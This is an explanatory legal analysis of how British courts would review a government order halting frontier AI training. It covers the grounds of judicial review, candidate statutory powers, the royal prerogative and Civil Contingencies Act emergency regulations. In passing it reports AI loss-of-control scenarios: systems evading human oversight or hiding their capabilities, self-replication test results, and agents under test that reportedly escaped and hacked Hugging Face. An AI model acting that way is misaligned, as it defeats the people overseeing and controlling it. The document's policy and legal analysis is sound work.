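# How British courts would review a government order stopping frontier AI work: national security deference, the Civil Contingencies Act and the Human Rights Act

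## The question and the law needed to follow it

In judicial review, a UK court decides whether a public body, such as a council, regulator or minister, acted lawfully. A company could use it to challenge a minister's order to stop developing an artificial intelligence model. Here, a halt order means any binding government measure that stops a developer from training, running or researching a frontier AI model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. No UK court had ruled on a halt order by December 2026, so anyone predicting what a judge would do has to argue from cases about other matters, such as trade union membership at an intelligence agency, deportation and the loss of citizenship.

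Suppose a company is training a new frontier model at a laboratory and a data centre in the UK. A minister orders it to stop the training, lock the model's weights so that nobody can copy, alter or run them, and suspend related research. The order lasts 30 days. The minister relies on an assessment that the model may escape human control, and gives the company a summary but keeps part of the assessment secret. The company still owns its chips, code and weights, but cannot use them as it wants while the order lasts. It thinks the assessment is wrong and asks its lawyers whether a court would lift the order.

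### Frontier AI and loss of control

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes such a model as layers of connected processing units, where the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, which is why the minister wants them locked. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so a month's stop matters to the company. The report also found that recent gains had come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power when in use. Stopping only the big training run would let much of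 that work continue, which is why the order also bans related research.

The models that count as "frontier" change over time. The nearest thing to an official definition comes from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests these models, whose *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) refers to "the most advanced AI systems". A legal order would have to be more precise, either naming the model or setting a technical threshold, because a company must be able to tell what it may not do.

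The danger in the minister's assessment is loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, a press release of 12 October 2026 about cyber security law and AI incidents, uses the term for cases "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop supervising a system properly, perhaps because its decisions come too fast to check or because they trust it too much. In the active form, the system undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it can do. The example order concerns the active form.

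The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas. Its evidence stops at December 2025, when some of those capabilities were improving quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the AI Security Institute described tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time; by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. But the tasks were simplified, and the Institute thought models of that date were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions. It still treats the risk as a research priority because the worst outcome would be irreversible.

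More recent work has not settled the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found "weak plausibility" for loss of control scenarios but recommended continued monitoring. The same month, according to the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest models and officials were working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. A minister who made the example order would be acting on a forecast that informed people dispute, and possibly on test results that nobody outside government and the company had seen.

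The minister would almost certainly also describe the danger as one of national security. The minister could cite the October 2025 threat update by Sir Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, which included autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" among potential future risks (quoted by the House of Lords Library). This would matter in court because British judges have long deferred to ministers more on national security than on most other subjects.

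### What Parliament can do and what a minister can do

Parliamentary sovereignty is the rule that Parliament can make or repeal any law, and that no court may strike down an Act of Parliament. Courts in the United States and Germany, by contrast, can annul statutes. If Parliament passed an Act closing the company's laboratory, British judges would apply it. Parliament can also legislate quickly. The Coronavirus Act 2020 went from introduction to royal assent in six days. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), a case about the ban on hunting with dogs, some of the judges suggested in passing that the rule might have a limit, for instance if Parliament tried to abolish judicial review. No court has yet refused to apply an Act on that basis.

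Ministers have no such protection. A minister who orders a company to do something needs a legal power to do it, and the courts decide how far that power extends. Urgency and good intentions do not make up for a missing power. Not every ministerial statement is an order, however. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said developers should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, the Cabinet Office reported. He was urging them, and a company could ignore him without breaking any law, so it would have had no legal obligation to ask a court to remove. The order in the example binds the company, so a court can review it.

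### The grounds of review

In a judicial review, the company has to show that the minister's decision was legally flawed. Even if the judge found its experts fairly persuasive that the model is safe, the order might still stand, because the judge does not remake the decision. Lord Diplock grouped the ordinary legal flaws under three heads in the GCHQ case of 1984, and lawyers still use his list with small changes of wording.

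Illegality means that the minister had no power to make the order, misread the power, or used it for a purpose that Parliament did not intend. If an Act let the minister protect a data centre from intruders, and the minister used that power to stop research there, the company would argue illegality. This ground concerns the meaning of legal words, and judges regard themselves as the experts on that.

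Irrationality is much harder to prove. The company must show that no reasonable minister could have made the order, or that the reasoning behind it contains a serious logical gap. Lawyers often call this *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, after a 1947 case. A court would probably find the order irrational if the secret assessment concerned a different model and the minister had confused the two, but probably not if the minister had only read ambiguous test results cautiously.

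Procedural unfairness concerns how the minister reached the decision. The minister must usually tell the company the substance of the case against it and let it answer before the order takes effect. Urgency and secrecy can both reduce these duties, and the example order involves both.

The Human Rights Act 1998 added further arguments. Under section 6, a public authority, including a minister, acts unlawfully if it acts incompatibly with a Convention right, unless an Act of Parliament left it no choice. Convention rights are the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights that the 1998 Act makes enforceable in UK courts. Companies hold some of these rights, and the most obvious one here is Article 1 of Protocol 1 (A1P1), which protects possessions. A state may interfere with possessions, but the interference must be proportionate: its aim must be important enough, and it must actually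 serve that aim, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance overall.

A judge reviewing the 30-day stop for irrationality asks whether a reasonable minister could have ordered it. If the test is proportionality, the judge also asks whether a milder order, perhaps locking the weights while letting the research continue, would have protected the public well enough.

A case decided on 30 October 2026 involved both kinds of review. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had issued notices under the Online Safety Act 2023 demanding content moderation data from Meta, X and TikTok. The companies sought judicial review, and the Divisional Court, which is the High Court sitting with two or more judges, dismissed their claims. According to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the court left Ofcom to decide what information it "requires" and checked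 only that the assessment was rational. But the court decided for itself whether the notices were proportionate, as the Act requires, and it wanted evidence. X had said that compliance would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Indian Express's *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. The companies lost on proportionality because they had not separated the extra cost of the notices from the cost of duties they already had.

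A developer under a halt order would find that last step easier, because it could count idle chips and missed deadlines from the day the order arrived. The analogy is weaker in other ways. Ofcom sought data, did not stop anyone's work, and did not rely on secret intelligence. The court did not decide how to treat the cumulative effect of repeated requests, and a similar problem would arise if a minister renewed a 30-day order every month.

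National security can affect all these grounds in two ways that are easy to confuse. A question is non-justiciable if it is unsuitable for a court to decide. The court then leaves it wholly to government or Parliament, so a company cannot argue its case on that question. Deference means that the court still decides the question but gives extra weight to the judgment of a minister or Parliament, which makes the company's case harder to win.

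### The courts

If the laboratory is in England or Wales, the company applies to the Administrative Court, which is part of the High Court. It must do so promptly, and within three months at the latest, and a judge must give permission before a full hearing. The losing side can seek permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal and then to the Supreme Court, the final court for the whole UK in cases of this kind. In Scotland the company would go to the Court of Session in Edinburgh, where a single judge normally hears the case first and a larger bench, the Inner House, hears the appeal. Northern Ireland has its own High Court and Court of Appeal, and cases from there and from Scotland can also go on to the Supreme Court.

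The ordinary timetable is poorly suited to a 30-day order. In England the minister has 21 days after receiving the claim to file a first response, so most of the month could pass before a judge decided whether the case should proceed. The company would have to ask for an urgent hearing. Courts can move fast when they see a reason to. On 28 August 2019 the Queen, on Boris Johnson's advice, ordered the suspension of Parliament for about five weeks. The High Court in London held that the dispute was non-justiciable, Scotland's Inner House held that the suspension was unlawful, and the Supreme Court heard both appeals together and ruled against the government on 24 September, less than a month after the order.

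After going through the UK courts, the company could apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, normally within four months of the final domestic decision. That court considers only whether the state breached the Convention. Its judgment would bind the UK in international law, but the court cannot quash a British order, and the judgment would almost certainly come years after a 30-day stop had ended.

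### Four legal forms for one order

The government could use any of four kinds of legal instrument to order the company to stop training for 30 days, and what the court can do depends heavily on that choice.

The first is an Act of Parliament. Because of parliamentary sovereignty, a court cannot quash an Act. The most it could give the company on human rights grounds is a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the Act in force.

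Subordinate legislation means rules that ministers or others make under powers in an Act, such as emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. A court can quash these rules if they exceed those powers, and usually if they breach Convention rights, even when both Houses of Parliament have approved them.

A minister might instead make a decision under an existing Act, typically by sending a notice or direction to one company. The court can quash that decision without affecting the Act, so much of the argument is about what the Act permits.

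Lastly, the government could act under the royal prerogative, the powers of the Crown that do not come from any Act of Parliament and that ministers mostly exercise, such as making treaties. Because there is no statute to interpret, the court first has to decide whether the power exists, and then whether its use in the particular case is justiciable. The company would have a weaker human rights remedy if the government used a prerogative Order in Council (a formal order that the monarch makes on ministers' advice), because the Human Rights Act classes it as primary legislation, like an Act of Parliament. A court can therefore only declare the order incompatible with Convention rights, although it can still quash it on the ordinary grounds.

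Parliament has not created a specific power to stop frontier AI work. The House of Lords Library recorded at the start of 2026 that the UK had no AI-specific legislation. Later that year, the government declined to commit to an AI Bill in its answer to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The government had already rejected a dedicated shutdown power, as LBC reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). A minister who wanted to stop the company's training run tomorrow would have to look for authority in powers designed for other emergencies and other industries.

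## Which legal powers could carry a halt order

Government lawyers would probably look first at the National Security and Investment Act 2021, because ministers already use it to issue binding orders to technology companies on national security grounds. They would also look at the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026, and at the royal prerogative. If none of these worked, ministers could ask Parliament for a new Act or make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

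### The National Security and Investment Act 2021

The 2021 Act is about who controls companies and technology. A minister can use it only when there is a trigger event, meaning that someone has gained control of a company or an asset, or is about to. A buyer can gain control of a company by crossing 25% of its shares or votes, or by acquiring enough influence to shape its policy. Acquiring a right to use an asset, or to direct how others use it, also counts as gaining control. Assets include land, equipment and information with economic value, such as source code and algorithms.

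If the minister reasonably suspects that the acquisition creates a risk to national security, the minister can call it in for assessment. During the assessment, an interim order can stop the parties from doing anything that would prejudice it. Afterwards the minister can make a final order requiring people to do or not do particular things, as long as its terms are necessary and proportionate to deal with the risk. These orders can cover much more than company takeovers. The first deal that a minister blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology.

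The company in the example wrote its own code and is training its own model on chips it already has, so there is no acquisition to call in. If an investor had recently bought a quarter of the company's shares, or the company had bought new chips (which count as assets), a minister might try to call in that acquisition, but the risk would have to arise from it. A new investor would not have created the risk if the model would be just as dangerous under the old shareholders.

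The chips give the minister a slightly better argument, since the company could not have trained the model without them. A court would probably still reject it, because accepting it would let ministers take charge of a company's research after almost any purchase of computing equipment, and Parliament passed the National Security and Investment Act to control investment. The final orders that companies have challenged in court concerned real acquisitions. The Act contains no general power to stop research, but it would help a minister if a foreign buyer were taking over the laboratory, because an interim order could then stop the transfer of the model's weights.

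### Directions under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the UK's cyber security rules for services such as energy, water, transport and health care. It was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Ministers cannot use any powers in a Bill until it receives royal assent, and even then they often have to bring parts of the Act into force by separate regulations.

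The part of the Bill closest to a halt order is a power to give directions for national security purposes (clause 43 at committee stage). The Secretary of State could direct an organisation that the Bill regulates to take particular steps. When the government introduced the Bill in November 2025, it gave the examples of stepping up monitoring and isolating high-risk systems. The directions would be binding. Felix's *Building a resilient nation*, an article for the security industry, put the Bill's fines for non-compliance at up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover.

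According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026), the Bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. A centre used to train a frontier model would be far above both thresholds. The minister could direct the developer if it owns the centre, or direct the operator to disconnect the machines if the developer rents computing power. Either direction would stop the training run, but a direction to the operator would not prevent the developer's staff from continuing their research elsewhere or resuming the run in another country with a copy of the weights.

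The harder question is whether a halt order would fit the purpose of the power. Under *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the leading case on improper purpose, ministers must keep to the purposes of the Act. The long title of UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) refers to the security and resilience of systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". If the company's AI agents had broken out of a test and entered other customers' systems in the same data centre, an order to isolate the machines running them would easily fit that purpose. This is realistic, since agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 escaped and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

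In the example, though, nothing has broken out yet. The minister fears what the model may do once it is more capable, and would have to argue that stopping its training now protects the networks of hospitals and power companies later. A judge might accept that if tests had shown the model to be very good at hacking. The ban on related research would be harder to defend, because most laboratory experiments threaten nobody's network. So, on the right facts, the Bill could perhaps support a narrow order to disconnect a training cluster, but probably not the whole example order.

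Parliament might not see such a direction in full. In committee on 10 February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the minister to confirm that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions even where the government had redacted them, and the minister said yes. A letter of 19 February then described the government's "default position" on copies of directions, which Spencer told the committee was "something slightly different", as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records. A default allows exceptions, and a secret assessment of an unreleased AI model is a likely one. The company's legal challenge could then be the main check on the minister.

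### The Bill's clause on AI agents

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an AI amendment to the Bill, and the Lords agreed to it a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow.

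Commentators disagreed about how much the clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. She argued that if an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could come within the Bill as a "critical supplier", a category meant for businesses whose failure would disrupt an essential service. Miller, the chief technology officer of an AI security firm, complained in *Cyber security* that the clause did too little, describing it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example in the November debate, he had none ready and said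 he might need to reply by letter.

Both wrote opinion pieces, and Miller's firm works in the field. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would let ministers examine models and require tests, and a power to require tests does not include a power to forbid training. Ministers might later try to write a stop power into the secondary legislation, and a court would have to decide whether a clause about investigating incidents was wide enough to support it.

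The clause might matter more as a source of evidence. A minister making a halt order under another power would need facts about the company's systems that perhaps only the company has. On Miller's account, though, the power to gather information applies only after an incident, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. On that account, the power would not cover the model in the example, which has caused no incident.

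### The royal prerogative and *De Keyser*

If no statute authorised a halt order, the government might rely on the royal prerogative, citing the Crown's old responsibility for defending the realm or keeping the peace. It would have to show that this power covers a private laboratory in peacetime. Courts will apply an existing prerogative to new circumstances, but they will not let ministers create a new one. The *Case of Proclamations* (1610) established that the Crown cannot create a criminal offence without Parliament. A company would therefore not commit a crime merely by ignoring a prerogative order, and the government would have to ask a court for an injunction.

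The government's best precedent is *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964), a Scottish appeal. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to stop the advancing Japanese army from using them. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the prerogative had covered the destruction but that the Crown owed the company compensation. Parliament cancelled the debt with an Act in 1965. The case shows that the prerogative can extend to destroying private property, which is more drastic than pausing its use. But the Japanese army was days away, whereas the example order concerns a disputed forecast about a British company's software.

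A second obstacle comes from *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920). In 1916 the War Office took over a London hotel to house Royal Flying Corps staff, and the owners sought compensation. The Crown replied that it had acted under the prerogative to defend the realm and owed them nothing. But an Act of 1842 already let the Crown take land for defence, on terms that included payment, and the House of Lords held that the Crown had to follow it. While a statute covers the same matter as a prerogative power, ministers must use the statute and accept its conditions.

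The Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make emergency regulations, subject to time limits and parliamentary control. A developer would argue that the Act covers a halt order, so ministers should not be able to avoid those conditions by relying on the prerogative instead. The government could answer that no statute deals with training AI models, but this would be a weak answer. The 1842 Act did not mention flying corps either, and it still displaced the prerogative because it regulated the taking of property for defence.

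The government's better reply relies on a 1987 Court of Appeal case about riot equipment. The Home Secretary had offered plastic bullets and CS gas to chief constables without the consent of their local police authorities, and the Northumbria authority argued that the Police Act 1964 left him no power to do so. The court found for him on the statute, but also held that a prerogative power to keep the peace survived alongside the Act. One of the judges, Lord Justice Purchas, distinguished *De Keyser* because the Crown there had interfered with a private owner's rights, whereas the Home Secretary was trying to protect the public. A halt order would protect the public by taking away a company's use of its own property, so the company's rights would be interfered with as the hotel owners' were in *De Keyser*.

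Once passed, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could make it harder for the government to rely on the prerogative, even before ministers bring it into force. In the *Fire Brigades Union* case (1995), Parliament had passed a compensation scheme for victims of crime, but the Home Secretary decided not to bring it into force and set up a cheaper scheme under the prerogative. The House of Lords held by three to two that this was unlawful. A minister who used the prerogative to avoid the Bill's directions power and its safeguards would face a similar argument, although the comparison is closer if the order concerns a data centre's security than if it concerns research.

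### A new emergency Act

Parliament could remove these doubts by creating the power, and it can do so in a day. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it returned from its Easter break to pass the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025, which received royal assent that evening. The government feared that British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was about to let the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe run out of raw materials. Blast furnaces are extremely hard to restart once they cool, so a few weeks' delay might have closed the plant permanently.

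The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 lets the Secretary of State give a steel company in England a notice saying how it must use particular assets. If the company does not comply, the minister can send people in, by force if necessary, to do the work. Disobeying a notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A draftsman could adapt most of this for a halt order by letting the minister tell an AI developer how it must not use its chips and weights. The new Act would need to cover laboratories throughout the UK, and Westminster has the power to pass such a law.

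The steel case was easier in two respects. First, anyone could see whether coal and iron ore were arriving, and few people disputed that the furnaces would fail without them. A minister seeking an AI Act would be asking Parliament to legislate in a day on a contested assessment, part of which most members could not read. Second, the steel notices required a company to keep doing what it already did. A notice to stop has to describe what must stop, and a hurried drafter could easily get that wrong. If the Act referred only to "training", the company might argue that it could keep refining the finished model or giving it more computing power when it runs.

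The design would also affect the company's chances in court. If an Act itself closed the laboratory, the company could do little more than ask for a declaration of incompatibility. Under the Steel Industry Act, the minister still has to decide whether to issue a notice and what to put in it, and a court can review that decision. An AI Act on the same model would give the minister a clear power and still leave the company a decision it could challenge.

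### The shutdown powers that MPs and peers proposed

Some parliamentarians wanted to create the power before an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed in May 2026. The amendment would have let the Secretary of State shut down an AI system, or the data centre hosting it, if the system posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they would have had to take measures to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before resuming operations.

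The government would have had to give operators as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. But a developer that only rented space in the data centre might have heard of the shutdown late, and would probably have had to bring its own judicial review. How much the operators' challenge would have added to judicial review depends on whether the judge could have reconsidered the risk or only checked the minister's decision for legal flaws.

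Eleven MPs from more than one party supported the amendment, as did ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. MPs did not vote on it when the Commons finished its first examination of the Bill on 16 June. They voted on three other amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Two were new clauses on other subjects, including a strategy for digital sovereignty. The third was about British citizens facing unfair trials abroad, according to Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 26* (2026).

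ControlAI has also drafted a complete statute, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would make it a crime to develop artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as an AI system able to cause serious damage to UK security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

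Two of its powers would cover most of the example order. Under clause 26, the minister could suspend an activity if a company had probably broken the Act, or was likely to, and continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Under clause 29, the minister could give an "emergency direction" to stop an activity or the use of a system, even without a breach, if one of the model's dangerous skills, such as hacking or obtaining money on its own, had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to UK security. A direction could last up to six months, and the minister could renew it after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons. A separate notice under clause 27 could forbid the company to delete or alter its data, which would help keep the weights unchanged.

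The draft would also give the company some good arguments. The minister would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Clause 29 also requires a direction to specify its grounds, "including the evidence or assessment on which the Secretary of State relies", with no exception for secret material. A company that received only a summary, as in the example, could argue that the minister had broken the clause, and a court might well agree. The draft provides no special appeal, so the company would have to use judicial review.

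### The government's refusal and what followed

In early September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment in the Lords to create what he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". He argued that the government "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", as LBC reported. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, has also argued that the government lacks the powers it would need in an AI crisis. Ministers can already make emergency regulations, and the Bill may soon let them issue directions, but neither power was written for an emergency AI shutdown, and a company could contest the use of either.

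The government refused on 11 September. A spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that people abroad could still develop or misuse a model even if ministers kept British users away from it. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work and the Bill's protection for essential services. Officials added that the government was exploring further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

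The point about other countries is a fair objection to a power that only cuts off British users. It is weaker against an order like the one in the example, where the dangerous model is in a British data centre and the minister wants to keep it there. A company under a halt order would still quote the statement in court, since it suggests that stopping work in one country may achieve little if competitors continue abroad.

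The refusal does not prove that ministers lack the power, because a court decides what an Act permits from its words and purpose, and a press statement about a proposed amendment is very weak evidence of either. A minister's statement to Parliament about the Bill could matter more. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1992), judges may consult such a statement if it is clear and the Act's wording is ambiguous. For example, if a minister had told the Lords that the Bill's directions could not be used to shut down an AI model, the company would have a strong argument against a later minister who used them for that.

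A month after the refusal, the Cabinet Office announced that the government would consider strengthening the Bill and the wider rules against AI risks, including loss of control. It also promised work on how to identify and report near misses. It warned that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The AI minister said "We will use every power at our disposal" and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The amendment of 19 October followed a week later.

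By the end of November the government was describing the danger in stronger terms. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on the 30th that the world was at a "tipping point". The AI Security Institute had written to him that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this remained highly uncertain, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). A minister defending a halt order would rely on that letter, and the company challenging it would point to the uncertainty.

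None of the measures Burnham announced for the UK in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* would give a minister the power to stop a company's training run, though the first principle he wanted other countries to accept was that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". He proposed to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that the UK was to lead in 2027. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences. The government would also pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with one more amendment committing the government to review whether the Bill's rules should cover its own services.

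## Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act

Ministers who wanted the whole example order without waiting for a new Act would have to use Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which lets the government make temporary law in an emergency. That law can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including stopping a training run, so a company would contest whether the conditions for using Part 2 were met. No court has ruled on those conditions, because ministers have never used Part 2. Both sides would have to argue from the wording of the Act and from cases about the lockdown rules of 2020 and 2021, which ministers made under other Acts.

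### Which harms count as an emergency

Section 19 covers three kinds of emergency: an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, one that threatens serious damage to the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. A threat to national security therefore counts only if it comes from war or terrorism. The environmental kind covers contamination and the destruction of plant or animal life. Terrorism has the same meaning as in the Terrorism Act 2000, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A laboratory whose software might escape is not acting for such a cause. So a minister who considers the model a national security threat would still have to show a threat to human welfare.

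Human welfare has a closed definition. An event or situation threatens it "only if" it involves, causes or may cause at least one of these:

- loss of life, illness or injury
- homelessness
- damage to property
- disruption of a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of a communication system, transport facilities or health services

Loss of control over an AI system is not on the list, and neither is harm to democracy or to the economy in general. The 2003 draft bill covered threats to "the political, administrative or economic stability of the United Kingdom", but the government removed those words before introducing the bill in January 2004, as Statewatch's *Civil Contingencies Bill* records. A company could use that history to challenge an assessment based on vague claims about AI destabilising society.

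An official could avoid the problem by spelling out how the harm would happen. For example, a model that might break into the electricity grid's control systems might disrupt the energy supply and cause deaths in hospitals. The official would only have to show that the event "may cause" such harm, which is a low threshold. Shortly before the bill became law, the opposition in the Lords complained that the definition was still too wide (Hansard, 2004). The event must threaten serious damage in the UK or a part or region of it, but it can happen abroad. A minister could fairly easily name a listed harm for most of the scenarios that worry the AI Security Institute.

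### Whether the emergency is "about to occur"

Timing is a harder problem for the minister. Under section 21, an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur".

If the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and were shutting down hospital systems across the north of England, an emergency would clearly be occurring, and the company could only dispute the terms of the regulations. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face damaged one business, but a break-in like that does not by itself threaten serious damage to human welfare in the UK. A minister responding to a similar escape would need evidence that the agents were likely to go on to worse targets.

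In the example, nothing has escaped. Suppose the secret assessment predicts that the model could evade human control after about four more months of training. In ordinary English, something four months away is not "about to occur". The minister's better argument relies on the word "situation". The training run is a situation that exists today and threatens serious damage, so on this reading the emergency is already occurring, even though the damage is months away. There is some sense in this, because if engineers found a crack in a dam and expected the dam to fail by the summer, most people would say that it threatens the town now.

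The company would answer that this reading makes the words "about to occur" almost redundant, since anything about to happen would already be a threatening situation, and that it would also treat every hazardous industry as a permanent emergency. A court would probably ask how closely the model resembled the cracked dam. If the model had tried to copy itself out of the laboratory during tests, the minister could point to a specific defect in a specific system and could well succeed. A general forecast about where frontier AI is heading would probably not be enough.

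The Act gives the minister some protection, because the person making the regulations only has to be "satisfied" that the conditions exist. But in the *Tameside* case (1976), the House of Lords held that the Education Secretary had no proper basis for being satisfied that a council was behaving unreasonably over its schools. The minister evaluates the facts, while the court checks that there were facts to evaluate and that the minister understood the legal test. The court would therefore decide what "about to occur" means, and the minister would have more freedom in judging how close this model was to escaping. An argument about what that phrase means is one of the company's better ones, because a judge could accept it without disagreeing with the AI Security Institute about AI.

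### Necessity, urgency and the power that ministers refused

Section 21 also requires that new provisions be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency, and that the need for them be urgent.

Where ministers could make the same provision under another Act, emergency regulations still count as necessary if using that Act would risk serious delay, if it might not work well enough, or if ministers cannot find out in time whether it applies. "Serious delay" means a delay that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it. The doubt about whether directions under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could reach a training run would therefore weaken a direction, but it also gives ministers a reason to make emergency regulations instead. But if the Bill were in force and a direction to the data centre would plainly stop the run by the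 evening, ministers would struggle to show that they needed regulations for that part of the order.

The company would also point out that ministers had refused this power when they rejected the Lords amendment in September 2026. If ministers then made emergency regulations in the new year, the company would argue that they had created the urgency themselves.

This argument is legally weak. The Act requires an urgent need but has no condition about who caused the urgency. Its test of existing legislation applies to the law ministers already have, even if they could have asked for more. It would be strange for the public to lose the Act's protection because a minister had misjudged the risk a few months earlier.

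The refusal matters more as evidence, because a judge would want to know what had changed since September. Alarming new test results would be a complete answer. If ministers had only the forecast they already had when they refused the amendment, they would find it difficult to explain why the need had become urgent. They would also have to address the steel Act of April 2025, which Parliament passed in a day. Part 2 does not require ministers to try for an Act first, but if both Houses are sitting and the danger is four months away, a judge is likely to ask why Parliament could not have legislated.

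### What the regulations could contain

Once the conditions are met, section 22 lets the regulations contain whatever the person making them thinks appropriate for dealing with the emergency. Its examples include banning specified activities, requisitioning or confiscating property with or without compensation, and giving ministers power to issue directions. A ban would cover training and research, and a requisition would let officials take custody of the machines that hold the model weights. Ministers could write the halt into the regulations or use them to give themselves the power to direct named companies. The power to direct would be more flexible, but a company could then challenge both the regulations and the direction.

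The King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council. A senior minister, meaning the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or a Treasury commissioner, can make them alone only if arranging an Order would cause serious delay. The Privy Council can meet at short notice, so a minister who signed alone because of a danger four months away would need to explain why arranging an Order would have caused serious delay.

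Whoever makes the regulations must begin them with a statement. It must describe the emergency and declare that the conditions are met, that every provision is appropriate, that the effect is "in due proportion" to the part of the emergency it addresses, and that the regulations are compatible with Convention rights. The government promised the declaration on Convention rights after a commitment to a Liberal Democrat MP in committee (Hansard, 2004). The statement does not prove these claims, but the company's lawyers can use it as a checklist. If the minister declared that the research ban was in due proportion and the file contained nothing about milder options, they would argue that nobody had really considered the question.

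Under section 23, emergency regulations cannot conscript people, ban strikes or change criminal procedure. Any offence they create must be tried by magistrates, or in Scotland by a sheriff sitting without a jury, and can carry at most three months in prison and a fine at level 5 on the standard scale. A level 5 fine is now unlimited in England and Wales but capped at £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. A £5,000 fine would be unlikely to deter a frontier developer, so for a laboratory in Edinburgh the government would have to rely on the threat of prison for managers or on seizing the machines.

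The regulations must name the parts of the UK or the English regions they apply to. They must also require a senior minister to appoint an emergency coordinator for each English region covered and for each other part of the UK covered. These requirements are easy to overlook in a hurry and fit awkwardly with an order against one company, but they are mandatory, and an order that omitted them would be open to challenge. The company could not rely on a failure to consult the devolved governments, because the Act provides that regulations remain valid without that consultation.

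### Thirty days and an early vote

Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, the length of the example order. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is not due back within five days, it must be recalled. The Houses can also amend the regulations or end them early if both agree.

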